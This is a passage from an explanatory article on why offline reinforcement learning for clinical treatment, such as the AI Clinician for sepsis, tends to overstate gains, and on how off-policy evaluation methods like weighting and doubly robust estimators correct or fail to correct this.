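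Errors in random directions mostly cancel out, so a model can describe the average patient well even when many of its details are wrong. But a search for the best policy favours treatments whose benefits the model overestimates. Suppose five patients in severe shock received an unusual combination of drugs and all five recovered. If the true chance of recovery was 60%, this would happen about 8% of the time. A model that estimates probabilities by counting outcomes will put the chance of recovery at 100%. The best policy according to the model then gives the combination to every patient in severe shock, and may even choose treatments that move other patients into that state. A model with thousands of combinations of state and treatment is likely to contain many flukes like this.

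Zhao points out that a new policy can also create a new mix of patients for whom the model is unreliable, even if the policy does well at first. The further the policy departs from past practice, the more of it is untested.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known example of this second approach is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital, taken from the public database MIMIC-III, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units.

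The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps. At each step, 48 variables described the patient, including vital signs, laboratory results and earlier illnesses. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 750 states, and two more states represented death and discharge. Each of the two drugs had five dose levels, including zero, which gave 25 possible actions. The only reward came at the end, and was +100 if the patient survived 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The test hospitals had no 90-day data, so the researchers used survival to discharge instead.

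To build the model, the researchers counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action. They then applied policy iteration, which calculates the value of a policy in the model, switches every state to its best-scoring action, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. The resulting Q-values satisfy the same equation as those of Q-learning, so here too, overestimates at later states raise the values of earlier ones.

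The model had little training data for its size. It was trained on four-fifths of the Boston patients, whose records averaged about 14 steps, so there were roughly ten steps for each of the 18,750 combinations of state and action. As a safeguard, the researchers left out transitions seen fewer than five times and limited the choice to actions that doctors took fairly often. But a survival rate of 80% estimated from five patients has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so chance could still make some estimates much too high.

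The researchers built 500 models from different clusterings and kept the one whose policy had the highest cautious estimate on the remaining Boston patients. In the test hospitals, the median estimate of the policy's value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' care. If we ignore the discount, 84.5 on this scale corresponds to a mortality of about 8%, half the hospitals' actual 16.4%. Such a gain would be extraordinary, because according to the paper, every attempt over the previous 10 to 15 years to find a new treatment that reduces deaths from sepsis had failed.

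On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. The researchers found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The public heard about the work through announcements such as Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, but in the paper the researchers called for clinical trials first.

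### The critique and the reply

A strong early criticism came from Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They noticed that the original paper also gave estimates for a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. In most of the 500 models, that policy scored higher than the doctors' care. Few doctors would believe that patients with sepsis do better without either treatment, so Jeter and colleagues concluded that something was wrong with the model, the evaluation or both.

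A month later, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, blamed the evaluation. The formula gives most weight to patients whose care matched the policy being tested. For the no-drug policy, these were the patients who received no drugs, who were also the healthiest. They argue that the AI policy does not have this problem because it recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave, whereas an important bias towards healthy patients would have led it to recommend mostly no treatment.

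Their explanation of the no-drug score is convincing, but it doesn't show that the AI policy's score is free of the same bias. The transition model produced the recommendations, and the bias is in the formula that scored them, so the recommendations themselves are a poor test for it. If the formula can favour one policy because the matching patients were healthier, it can favour another for the same reason. Jeter and colleagues also don't clearly separate training from scoring. They suggest that the AI Clinician learned to avoid difficult patients because the formula rewarded this, but the formula only helped to choose among the 500 models and had no part in training them.

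Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, because they had not yet received the code they had asked for. They used data from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. Their version again scored far above the doctors. But when they plotted its recommendations for one patient, it advised no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mmHg.

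Komorowski and colleagues fairly object that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that one hand-picked case proves little. They add that the doctors had also let this patient's blood pressure stay at about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose, which was very unusual and probably had an explanation outside the data. If so, the case also illustrates a problem with learning from such records, because the explanation was not available to the algorithm.

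Another criticism is that four-hour steps can hide the effect of vasopressors, which act almost at once. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start the drug, and the pressure can recover. The summary of that step may show a normal average pressure and a dose of vasopressor, and an algorithm could learn that patients with normal pressure benefit from the drug. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is "quite coarse" and describe it as a compromise between the amount of data available and the ability to follow rapid changes.

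Jeter and colleagues would have rewarded the algorithm for keeping blood pressure up as well as for survival. The reply's objection to this is more convincing. Randomised trials had found no difference in mortality between different blood pressure targets in sepsis, and several treatments that improved short-term measurements had worsened long-term survival. Rewarding blood pressure might therefore have replaced survival, a sound endpoint, with a poor one.

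Jeter and colleagues had also complained that nobody had shown how well the transition model fitted the data. In reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported a simulation of 2.5 million patients. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with an actual 22.5%, and the simulated records averaged 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42 in the data. But the simulation followed the doctors' policy, and a model built by counting what happened to the doctors' patients should reproduce their average mortality. The simulation did not test the model's predictions under the AI policy, where errors matter most.

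The same applies, to a lesser degree, to the evidence that the AI Clinician avoids rare treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the recommendation, but in the other 237, almost a third of the total, at most 5% did. Although a treatment chosen in 5% of decisions is not unheard of, its estimate may be based on very few patients.

Komorowski and colleagues say that their system is a proof of concept, that it may have learned some incorrect decisions, and that it is not ready for clinical use. They also cite a later randomised trial in which patients who received a vasopressor earlier than usual had better control of their shock. The trial supports the general direction of the recommendations, but it does not confirm the doses recommended in particular states, and better control of shock does not necessarily mean better survival.

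### When severity is missing from the records

Differences in how sick patients are can distort the predictions as well as the evaluation. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors have traditionally treated septic shock by giving fluids until the patient stops improving, and have started vasopressors only if the shock persists. Patients on vasopressors are therefore usually those for whom fluids were not enough. If the records capture only part of that difference in severity, vasopressors will look harmful because of confounding by severity.

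In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the recorded measurements put everyone in the same state, although half are much sicker than the rest. The doctors can see who is sicker, and they give most of those patients a vasopressor.

| Patients | Given the drug | Not given the drug | True survival with the drug | True survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 milder cases | 100 | 400 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
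| 500 severe cases | 400 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The drug helps both groups, but 332 of the 500 treated patients survive (66%), compared with 410 of the 500 untreated patients (82%). A predictor that cannot tell the groups apart therefore estimates that the drug lowers survival by almost 16 points, and the plug-in policy withholds it from everyone. Survival under the doctors' care is 74%. The policy is predicted to raise it to 82% but actually lowers it to 70%.

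In a sequence of decisions, this error spreads to earlier states. The affected state now looks 12 points better than it is under the chosen policy. An earlier treatment that always leads there 16 hours later will look 11.5 points better than it is, because discounting removes very little over four steps. The algorithm may therefore change its advice for patients who are not yet in that state, even if its predictions about the drug are accurate for them.

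Confounding can also make intensive treatment look good. Doctors sometimes decide that a patient is dying and that more drugs would be futile. In the records, these patients received low doses and then died, so higher doses look more successful by comparison. Komorowski and colleagues partly addressed this by excluding patients whose vasopressor had stopped by the end of data collection and who died within the next 24 hours, because their doctors had probably given up trying to save them. That rule misses patients whose doctors never started the drug or chose not to raise the dose. The remaining confounding could be one reason the AI Clinician favours more vasopressor, but it is impossible to tell from the records.

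Severity of illness also weakens the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations. Patients who are hard to stabilise are more likely to die, and they tend to receive unusually large or changing doses, which are more likely to differ from any recommendation. The comparison also averages the difference in dose over a patient's whole stay, as Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge, so someone who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counts as a perfect match.

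### Does a shorter time step help?

Most later studies of sepsis kept the four-hour step. Sun and Tang made the first controlled comparison of alternatives, using steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays from the MIMIC-III records. They followed the same procedure each time and adjusted the dose levels to the length of the step. They also paired each state with the treatment given in the following time window, so that a blood pressure reading would not already reflect the treatment it was paired with.

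Shorter steps increase the total error unless they make each prediction correspondingly more accurate. An excess of 0.01 per step adds up to 0.17 over 18 four-hour steps, but to 0.51 over 72 one-hour steps. Shorter steps also make evaluation harder, because a policy has more occasions to differ from what the doctors did, so fewer records resemble it from start to finish.

To compare policies trained with different time steps, Sun and Tang converted each policy's actions to the step length of each test set. They gave each policy a score that is roughly its estimated survival percentage. On the test data with one-hour steps, the one-hour policy scored 95.8, the two-hour policy 96.3 and the eight-hour policy 93.3, compared with 94.1 for the doctors. The four-hour policy scored highest, at 97.6, but its estimate was the least reliable of the four. On the test data with four-hour steps, the one-,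 two- and four-hour policies all scored 94.9.

Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable results overall, but the evidence for this is weak. The confidence intervals overlap, and the estimates on the one-hour test data were about as precise as averages over 26 to 50 patients, although the test set had about 2,750. The conclusion also depends on how they modelled the doctors' behaviour during training. It holds when the model looks up similar past patients. When they used a neural network instead, the pattern changed, and on the eight-hour test data the four-hour policy scored 97.1 and the one-hour policy 93.6.

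The discount factor also complicates the comparison. Sun and Tang give a single value for training, 0.99 per step. A reward received after 72 hours therefore keeps 49% of its weight with one-hour steps and 91% with eight-hour steps, so the policies may differ partly because some discounted survival more heavily. The study shows that step length affects both the policy and its score, and that use in earlier papers is not enough reason to choose four hours. It does not show that shorter steps make the recommendations safer. Sun and Tang warn that their policies often differ substantially from what doctors do, even when they score well.

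### A claim of superhuman performance

Other researchers have claimed large gains on the MIMIC-III records. Yu and Huang, for instance, report that their policy could greatly reduce mortality, but this too is an estimate from past data. The boldest claim is in the title of *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* (Böck, Malle and colleagues, 2022), which set out to answer some of the criticisms of the AI Clinician. It used one-hour steps, a new way of filling in missing measurements, and an algorithm that estimates the whole range of possible outcomes instead of only the average.

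Böck and colleagues randomly split the patients into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They built a separate simulator from each part. Each simulator was a table of how often patients moved from each of 600 states to each other state after each treatment. They learned the policy in the training simulator, then tried it on 10,000 simulated patients in each simulator.

| Endpoint and simulator | Recovery under the doctors' policy | Recovery under the learned policy |
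|---|---|---|
| 90-day survival, training | 88.47% | 99.80% |
| 90-day survival, test | 85.41% | 88.76% |
| 28-day survival, training | 89.63% | 99.95% |
| 28-day survival, test | 89.57% | 87.08% |

In the training simulator, the learned policy saves almost every patient. Böck and colleagues remark that, surprisingly, treatments can be chosen that guarantee recovery from every starting state, which no real treatment for sepsis does. The policy chose sequences of state and treatment combinations that happened to go well in the training data. Many of those combinations went less well in the test simulator, and 90-day recovery fell by 11 points.

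Böck and colleagues obtained these results with a policy that takes the best-scoring treatment half the time, the second best a quarter of the time, and so on. They chose it because, in their experiments, a policy that always took the best-scoring treatment could repeatedly send simulated patients in the test simulator back to states they had already visited, so that they neither died nor recovered. Even the milder policy kept almost none of its advantage over the doctors outside the simulator that produced it.

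The claim of "superhuman" performance is based on a 3.35-point gain in 90-day survival in the test simulator. But the doctors' policy scored 3.06 points higher in the training simulator than in the test simulator, so changing the sample of patients alone moved the result by nearly as much. When Böck and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random splits, recovery in the test simulators fell to about the doctors' level. With 28-day survival as the endpoint, the learned policy did about 2.5 points worse than the doctors.

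Böck and colleagues expect the gap between the two simulators to shrink as more data becomes available. It probably would, because much of the gap comes from chance differences between two samples of patients. But both simulators contain the same confounding, so with enough data their predictions could match and still be wrong about how the policy would affect patients.

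## Checking a policy on data it was not built from

The predicted survival rate of 90% in the dosing example came from 20 patients, 18 of whom survived. Rechecking the figure against the same 20 patients would always give 90%. A useful check needs patients whose outcomes the hospital did not use to choose the dose.

### What a fresh sample corrects

Suppose the hospital obtains the records of another 1,920 patients, whose doctors chose doses in the same way, and that 20 of them again received the high dose. At a true survival rate of 0.74, about 15 of the 20 will survive. The estimate drops from 0.90 to 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.56 to 0.94 by the textbook formula. Wilson's method, which is more accurate with so few patients, gives 0.53 to 0.89.

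The luck that put the high dose first in the old sample does not carry over to new patients. Over many fresh samples, the average estimate would equal the true survival rate of whichever dose the hospital had chosen. Each estimate still has ordinary sampling error, but that error no longer tends to make the chosen dose look better than it is.

The error is still large. Both intervals include 0.82, the survival rate at the standard dose, so the fresh sample corrects the inflated estimate but doesn't rule out the high dose. The hospital would need almost 120 high-dose patients, and therefore about 11,000 records, to have even a 50% chance of finding a significant difference between the two doses.

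Researchers who have no second dataset can make one by sample splitting. Before fitting anything, they set aside a random part of the records. They choose the policy using the rest and then estimate its value on the part they set aside. All of a patient's records have to go into the same part, or the two parts will share some of the same chance errors. Splitting leaves fewer records both for choosing the policy and for estimating its value. Like double Q-learning, it does not improve the choice of treatment or remove confounding.

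Sample splitting makes the final estimate trustworthy only if the evaluation method would be right, on average, for a policy fixed in advance. Some popular methods do not meet this condition.

### Estimating a policy's value from other people's decisions

The hospital's policy is easy to evaluate because it gives everyone the same dose and the doctors chose doses without regard to prognosis. Averaging the outcomes at that dose is enough. Most policies give different treatments to different patients, and doctors tend to give some treatments to sicker people. Off-policy evaluation, which means estimating the value of a new policy from records produced under another, has to allow for both.

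Let each of the n evaluation records contain a patient's description xᵢ, the treatment aᵢ that the doctors gave and the outcome yᵢ. Model-based evaluation ignores the outcomes and reports the policy's predicted value:

V̂ = the average of f̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ))

This is wrong by the predictor's average error at the recommended treatments, and more evaluation records do nothing to reduce that error.

Inverse probability weighting needs no predictor. It uses only the patients whose actual treatment matched the recommendation, and counts each of them several times to stand in for similar patients whose treatment did not match. Write b(a | x) for the probability that the doctors give treatment a to a patient like x. The weight wᵢ is 1/b(aᵢ | xᵢ) if the patient's treatment matched the policy, and 0 if it did not. The estimate is:

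V̂ = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / n

In the dosing example, one patient in 96 receives the high dose, so each high-dose patient has a weight of 96. Fifteen of these patients survive, so the estimate is 15 × 96 / 1,920, or 0.75. For a policy chosen on other data, the estimate is right on average if there is no confounding, the probabilities b are correct, and overlap holds for every recommended treatment.

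Being right on average is compatible with being badly wrong in a given sample. If 25 patients in the fresh sample happened to receive the high dose and 19 of them survived, the formula would give 19 × 96 / 1,920, or 0.95, although only 76% survived. With a few more patients it could exceed 1. The weighted form of the estimator avoids this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records:

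V̂ = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The result is always a weighted average of real outcomes, so it stays within the possible range. But it can be slightly biased in small samples, and it can fail more dangerously when a whole group of patients has no matches, as a later example shows.

The doubly robust estimator, also known as augmented inverse probability weighting, combines weighting with a predictor. It starts from the predicted value and corrects it by the predictor's errors on the patients who matched:

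V̂ = the average of f̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + wᵢ × (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))

The old predictor estimates survival at the high dose as 0.90. In the fresh sample, each survivor's outcome was 0.10 above this prediction, and each death was 0.90 below it. With 15 survivors and 5 deaths, the average difference is −0.15, and adding this correction lowers the estimate to 0.75.

| Method applied to the fresh sample | 15 of 20 high-dose patients survive | 19 of 25 high-dose patients survive |
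|---|---|---|
| Model-based, with the old predictor | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Weighted form | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Doubly robust | 0.75 | 0.725 |

The estimator is called doubly robust because, given enough data, it is right if either the probabilities or the predictor is right. When the probabilities are known, as in a randomised trial, even a terrible predictor only widens the confidence interval. Bastani and colleagues therefore treat weighting on data not used to build the policy as the standard, and the doubly robust form as a way to reduce its variance.

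Doctors don't record how likely they were to choose each treatment, so an analyst usually has to estimate b from the records. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, stresses that the results depend heavily on this estimate. If the true chance of a treatment for some kind of patient is 2% and the analyst estimates 1%, each matching patient counts twice as much as they should. The doubly robust form doesn't help when unrecorded severity distorts both the estimated probabilities and the predictor. In the earlier vasopressor example, weighting would put survival without the drug at 82% when the truth is 70%. A doubly robust estimate would also give 82% if its predictor were fitted to the same kind of records.

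#### Effective sample size

A few patients with huge weights can dominate an estimate. The effective sample size expresses this as the number of equally weighted patients that would give roughly the same precision:

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of matching patients, which for the high dose is 20 out of 1,920 records. If 100 patients match a policy, but 95 have a weight of 1 and 5 have a weight of 50, the effective sample size is only about 9, and the estimate depends mostly on the outcomes of the five patients with a weight of 50.

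### Evaluating a sequence of decisions

For a whole stay in intensive care, the weight is a product over all the decisions:

W = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / b(a₂ | s₂)] × …

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives treatment a in state s. If the policy always recommends a single treatment, this probability is 1 when the doctors gave that treatment and 0 when they gave another, so one disagreement in three days removes the patient from the estimate. A policy that agrees with the doctors at 80% of decisions, independently each time, matches about 1.8% of records if the three days are divided into 18 four-hour steps, and about one in ten million if they are divided into 72 one-hour steps.

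Tang and Wiens (2021) explain in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a common remedy is to soften the policy, so that it gives the recommended treatment with a probability of, say, 99% and divides the remaining 1% among the others. Every record then keeps some weight, but the estimate is for the softened policy. They regard its value as usually close enough to the original's. The difference grows with the number of decisions, however. Over 20 steps, the softened policy departs from the original at least once in 18% of stays, or in 88% of stays with 10% softening.

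Fitted Q evaluation avoids products of weights altogether. It estimates the Q-function of the policy under test by repeatedly fitting a model to targets of this form:

target = r + γ × Q̂(s′, π(s′))

To value the next state, Q-learning takes the largest Q̂ over all treatments, whereas fitted Q evaluation uses Q̂ for the treatment the policy would give, so it does not select for overestimates at every step. Each round of fitting carries information back one more decision. After enough rounds, the policy's estimated value is the average of Q̂(s₁, π(s₁)) over patients' first states.

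Fitted Q evaluation still needs values for treatments the doctors may never have given in those states, so it extrapolates. If the model's form is wrong, the confounding is serious, or the data has a gap for those treatments and states, the error passes back through the rounds as it does in Q-learning. In that respect it is model-based, even though it does not simulate patients.

The doubly robust estimator also has a version for sequences. Working backwards from the end of a stay, with D = 0 after the last step, one calculates:

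Dₜ = Q̂(sₜ, π(sₜ)) + ρₜ × (rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

where ρₜ is the ratio π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ) for that step, and the estimate is the average of D₁ over patients. This is the single-decision correction applied once per step. The ratios still multiply along the way, so over a long stay the corrections can add more noise than the Q-function removes.

### Why a second predictor can repeat the first one's mistake

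With so much noise, an analyst may prefer to split the data and fit a second predictor to the part set aside. The analyst then builds the policy from the first predictor and evaluates it with the second, which was fitted to different patients. This works well for a simple survival rate. A second predictor fitted to the hospital's fresh sample would estimate 0.75 at the high dose, the same as weighting does.

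Now suppose the hospital uses shrinkage, adding 100 imaginary patients with 80% survival to each dose. A second predictor fitted to 20 fresh high-dose patients will estimate survival at (14.8 + 80) / 120, or 0.79, on average, when the true rate is 0.74. The estimate has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points across samples of that size, so almost all estimates would fall between 0.76 and 0.82. Their agreement would look like confirmation to someone who had repeated the exercise a hundred times. Simple weighting is right on average but has a standard error of 10 points.

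In general, if the evaluating predictor is independent of the policy:

average predicted value = true value + average of (f̂ − f) at the recommended treatments

Fitting the second predictor to independent data removes the part of the second term that comes from the two predictors sharing the same chance errors. It doesn't remove errors that recur in every sample, like those of the straight line and the ridge penalty, so the second predictor still tends to predict a good outcome for the treatment the first one chose.

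### A test in which no policy could help

An example from outside medicine shows why this matters. Resettlement agencies in the United States decide where to send arriving refugees and record who has a job after 90 days. In 2018, a team led by the political scientist Kirk Bansak proposed predicting each refugee's chance of employment in each location, then choosing the assignment with the highest total. They reported large gains, but they evaluated the assignment with the same predictors they had used to choose it.

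Bastani and colleagues simulated a version of this problem in which no assignment could raise the expected number of jobs. They copied the published distributions of age, education, country of origin and other characteristics, along with the shares of refugees sent to each of 43 locations. Each simulated refugee's chance of a job was the average of a personal score and a location score. A better location therefore raised everyone's chance by the same amount. Every location had a fixed number of openings, all of them filled, so moving one refugee to a better location meant moving another out of it, and the expected number of jobs stayed the same.

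They trained predictors on 33,000 refugees, optimised the assignment of 1,000 others, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. The past assignments were random with known probabilities, so there was no confounding, and the predictors passed the usual checks of accuracy and calibration. With gradient-boosted trees, the kind of predictor used in the 2018 study, the model-based evaluation still showed a spurious increase in employment of around 60%, equivalent to 20 extra jobs for every 100 refugees from a starting rate of 34%.

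Two other predictors, a regression with a penalty on its coefficients and "honest" random forests, showed a moderate bias. Honest forests use separate data to build each decision tree and to fill in its predictions. Bastani and colleagues warn against concluding that these methods are safer, because both produced larger biases in other versions of the simulation.

They also tried a check from a later refugee study, which refits the predictor to 250 random resamples of the training data and evaluates the same assignment with each refitted predictor. This reduced the bias of the boosted trees, but the bias was still large. It removed most of the bias of the random forests, although that result did not hold in other versions of the simulation. It did not help the penalised regression, because that model made the same errors on every resample. Inverse probability weighting gave estimates centred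 on the correct answer of zero, but with 43 locations and 1,000 refugees they varied too widely to be very useful.

Because the right answer is known in the simulation, we can tell that the evaluation method indicated success where success was impossible, even though past assignments were random and the predictors looked sound. The simulation does not show how large the bias would be in a hospital, which has fewer treatments to choose from and usually no limit on how many patients can receive each one. Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, enough for a convincing predictor but too little for a precise weighted estimate. Many medical datasets probably fall in this range.

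#### How common the practice is

Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* to see how often researchers rely on model-based evaluation. The search found 875 papers. A language model screened the titles and abstracts, and Bastani and colleagues read the 111 papers that remained. Of these, 55 estimated a model from data, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two of the 55 used model-based evaluation.

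Sixteen of those 53 papers were about healthcare. Thirty-five of the 53 used the same fitted model both to choose the policy and to score it, while four fitted an evaluation model to separate data. The most common defences were predictive accuracy (25 papers) and stability (19). Nine papers gave a confidence interval for the improvement, but none of the intervals accounted for the search for the best policy.

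The survey shows that authors and reviewers at a leading management journal have routinely accepted evidence that would look much the same if the improvement were zero. It does not show that the reported improvements are false. Because it covered only one management journal, it can't be used to estimate the exact share in medical journals, and the screening may have missed some papers.

### The reply from the refugee researchers

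Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the refugee researchers before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, which returns to the real data and evaluates the assignments with weighting. They argue that the agency had placed refugees without family ties in a way unrelated to their job prospects, so the past assignments were close to random.

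The table gives their results for the original 2018 data, predictors and assignments, as percentage points above the actual employment rate of 33.7%. The right-hand column comes from a modified version in which the locations that received under 1% of refugees form a single pool. Anyone the algorithm assigns to the pool goes to one of its locations at random. Pooling avoids very large weights.

| Method | Gain, locations separate (95% interval) | Gain, small locations pooled (95% interval) |
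|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | 12.5 |
| Weighted form | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |

The model-based gains are not consistently higher than the others, and Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse, another name for the optimiser's curse, did not drive the 2018 results. They suggest two reasons. Boosted trees may pull their predictions towards the average and so understate how much the best match helps. For newer data, they used a Bayesian method. Choosing its highest estimate introduces no bias if the method's starting assumptions are reasonable, which is also true of estimates with the right amount of shrinkage.

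Their evidence that matching helps is fairly good, but their evidence that the original estimate was unbiased is weaker. With locations kept separate, the doubly robust interval is 28 points wide, so it is compatible with no bias but also with a true gain of zero, in which case the model-based figure would be 13 points too high. Across all their analyses, 6 of the 30 intervals for the gain include zero.

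In the newer data, which covers everyone the agency placed in 2016, the model-based estimate of the gain stays between 6.5 and 8.4 points, while the weighted estimate ranges from 1.6 to 17.8. The weighted estimate varies with whether the analysts pooled small locations, how they obtained the probabilities and whether the algorithm had to assign refugees as they arrived. Most of the analyses use overlapping groups of refugees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

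The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Bastani and colleagues say that their simulation doesn't prove the refugee policies ineffective. They argue that researchers can't use a model-based gain to distinguish an effective policy from a useless one, and the reply bases its case on methods that can make this distinction.

### How weighting can reward neglect of the sickest

Weighting has its own weakness when a policy withholds treatment from patients whom doctors almost always treat. Suppose the records of 1,000 patients show clearly how ill each one is. Of these, 900 are mild cases who never get a certain drug, and 95% survive. The other 100 are severe cases, and each has a 98% chance of getting the drug, which raises their survival from 30% to 60%.

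A policy of treating the severe cases has a true value of 0.915, and a policy of treating nobody has a true value of 0.885. But there is a 13% chance that all 100 severe patients received the drug. In that case, only the 900 mild patients received care that matches the second policy, and the weighted form estimates that policy's value at 0.95. It then ranks above the better policy because the average includes none of the patients that treating nobody would have harmed. The unweighted formula gives 0.855 because it divides by all 1,000 records, which in effect counts the missing patients as deaths.

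The effective sample size does not reveal this problem. All 900 matching patients have a weight of 1, so the effective sample size is 900 out of 1,000. The total weight is more informative, because it should be about 1,000 but is 900, and the shortfall of 100 is the number of severe cases. Comparing the weighted severity of the matching patients with the severity of the whole group would reveal the problem directly.

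The unlucky case is common when a policy makes a sequence of decisions. Suppose doctors withhold the drug from mild patients at 95% of four-hour steps and from severe patients at 50%. About 40% of mild patients then go untreated for all 18 steps, compared with one severe patient in 262,144. In any real dataset, the estimate for a never-treat policy therefore comes entirely from mild cases. Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned of such problems in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), using sepsis as their main example. The no-drug policy's high score in the dispute over the AI Clinician probably arose in much the same way.

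Importance sampling estimates how well a policy would do by weighting the outcomes of patients whose actual treatment matched the policy's choice. The estimate is less reliable when it is used to learn or select a policy, because a policy scores better if it chooses different treatments for the patients who did poorly, so that their outcomes aren't counted. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) identifies this flaw and proposes a constraint that in effect limits policies to treatments in the data.

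### When the validation score becomes the target

A held-out sample stops being an independent check once someone uses it to make a choice. Reinforcement learning has many settings, such as the size of a neural network or the length of training, and each combination produces a different policy. Researchers commonly score these candidates on validation data, which are records set aside for comparing them, and keep the one with the highest score. The optimiser's curse then applies to whole policies. If 1,000 candidates were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score would be too high by 3.2 standard errors on average. In practice, candidates are similar and share many of their errors, so the excess is usually smaller.

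Tang and Wiens tested how well different methods pick a good policy from such a set. They used a sepsis simulator with 1,440 possible patient states, eight treatment combinations and a reward of +1 for survival or −1 for death. They trained 96 policies on 10,000 simulated patients and scored them on 10,000 others, then compared the rankings with the policies' true values, which they could calculate exactly. They repeated this ten times.

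| Method of scoring | Average rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted form, applied to whole stays | 0.74 |
| Simulation with a fitted model of patients | 0.66 |
| Doubly robust, with fitted Q evaluation | 0.64 |

A value of 1 means a perfect ranking. The Q-values from training the policies correlated below 0.3 with the truth, so they were almost useless for choosing between policies. The doubly robust method did worse than either of the two methods it combines, although in theory it should improve on both. It sometimes picked a policy that fell short of the best by more than 0.5, or roughly 25 percentage points of survival. With every method, though, the five highest-scoring policies nearly always included one about as good as the best.

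Fitted Q evaluation is slow because it needs a new series of models for each candidate policy. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using weighting to shortlist candidates and fitted Q evaluation to rank the shortlist. With a shortlist of 24, this two-step method chose policies at least as good as those from fitted Q evaluation alone, using a fraction of the computation. With only 500 validation patients, the two-step method did worse because weighting was too noisy to produce a reliable shortlist.

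A method can rank policies well and still score them inaccurately. The weighted estimates of decent policies were scattered over nearly the whole range from −1 to +1, and the scores based on simulated patients were near zero for almost every policy. A hospital could not have used either to estimate how many lives a policy would save. The setting also made evaluation easier. In the main experiments the simulated doctors chose among the eight treatments at random, so every treatment was well represented in every kind of patient, and there was no missing data or hidden severity. The results are therefore best read as an upper limit on how well these methods can work with hospital records.

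Candidate policies that differ less from current practice are easier to compare, because more of the records match them. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested several algorithms on standard control tasks and found that policies were easier to evaluate and rank when the algorithm kept them close to the policy that generated the data.

#### A search that ends below its starting point

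Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, show that raising a policy's validation score can lower its true value. They simulated decisions among ten actions, with 1,000 records for training and 1,000 for validation. A program tried 1,000 combinations of settings and scored each resulting policy by inverse probability weighting. The search started from the behaviour policy and could have kept it if it found nothing better.

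When the behaviour policy was random, the search found much better policies. When it was moderately good, the validation score rose greatly but the true value barely changed. When it was already close to the best, the validation score rose again, and nothing in the validation data showed that the search had ended with a policy substantially worse than the one it started from.

A program that used earlier trials to choose which settings to try next achieved higher validation scores than one that picked settings at random, but its policies were no better in the first two cases and worse in the third. It had learned to find settings whose scores were too high. Saito and Nomura propose using a cautious lower limit as the score, and mixing the behaviour policy back in when it seems to beat most of the candidates. In the case with a near-optimal behaviour policy, the mixing accounted for most of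 the benefit.

The experiments involve no patients, and their second dataset comes from an online fashion shop. But the case in which the search did harm is arguably the closest to medicine, where the behaviour policy is the judgement of trained doctors.

EpiCare, a 2024 benchmark, simulates long-term care. It is closer to clinical conditions than most control tasks, with short courses of treatment, incomplete observations and patients who respond differently from one another. Several off-policy estimators that are standard in medical reinforcement learning performed poorly in its tests. Offline reinforcement learning improved on the standard of care only with more data than most medical studies have.

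The simplest defence is to set aside a third part of the data and use it only once, after the researchers have settled on a single policy. The AI Clinician's developers did something similar when they chose among 500 models using data from one hospital and reported the chosen model's result on data from other hospitals. If the researchers adjust the policy after a disappointing result, however, the third part has become validation data too.

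### Choosing policies whose benefit can be demonstrated

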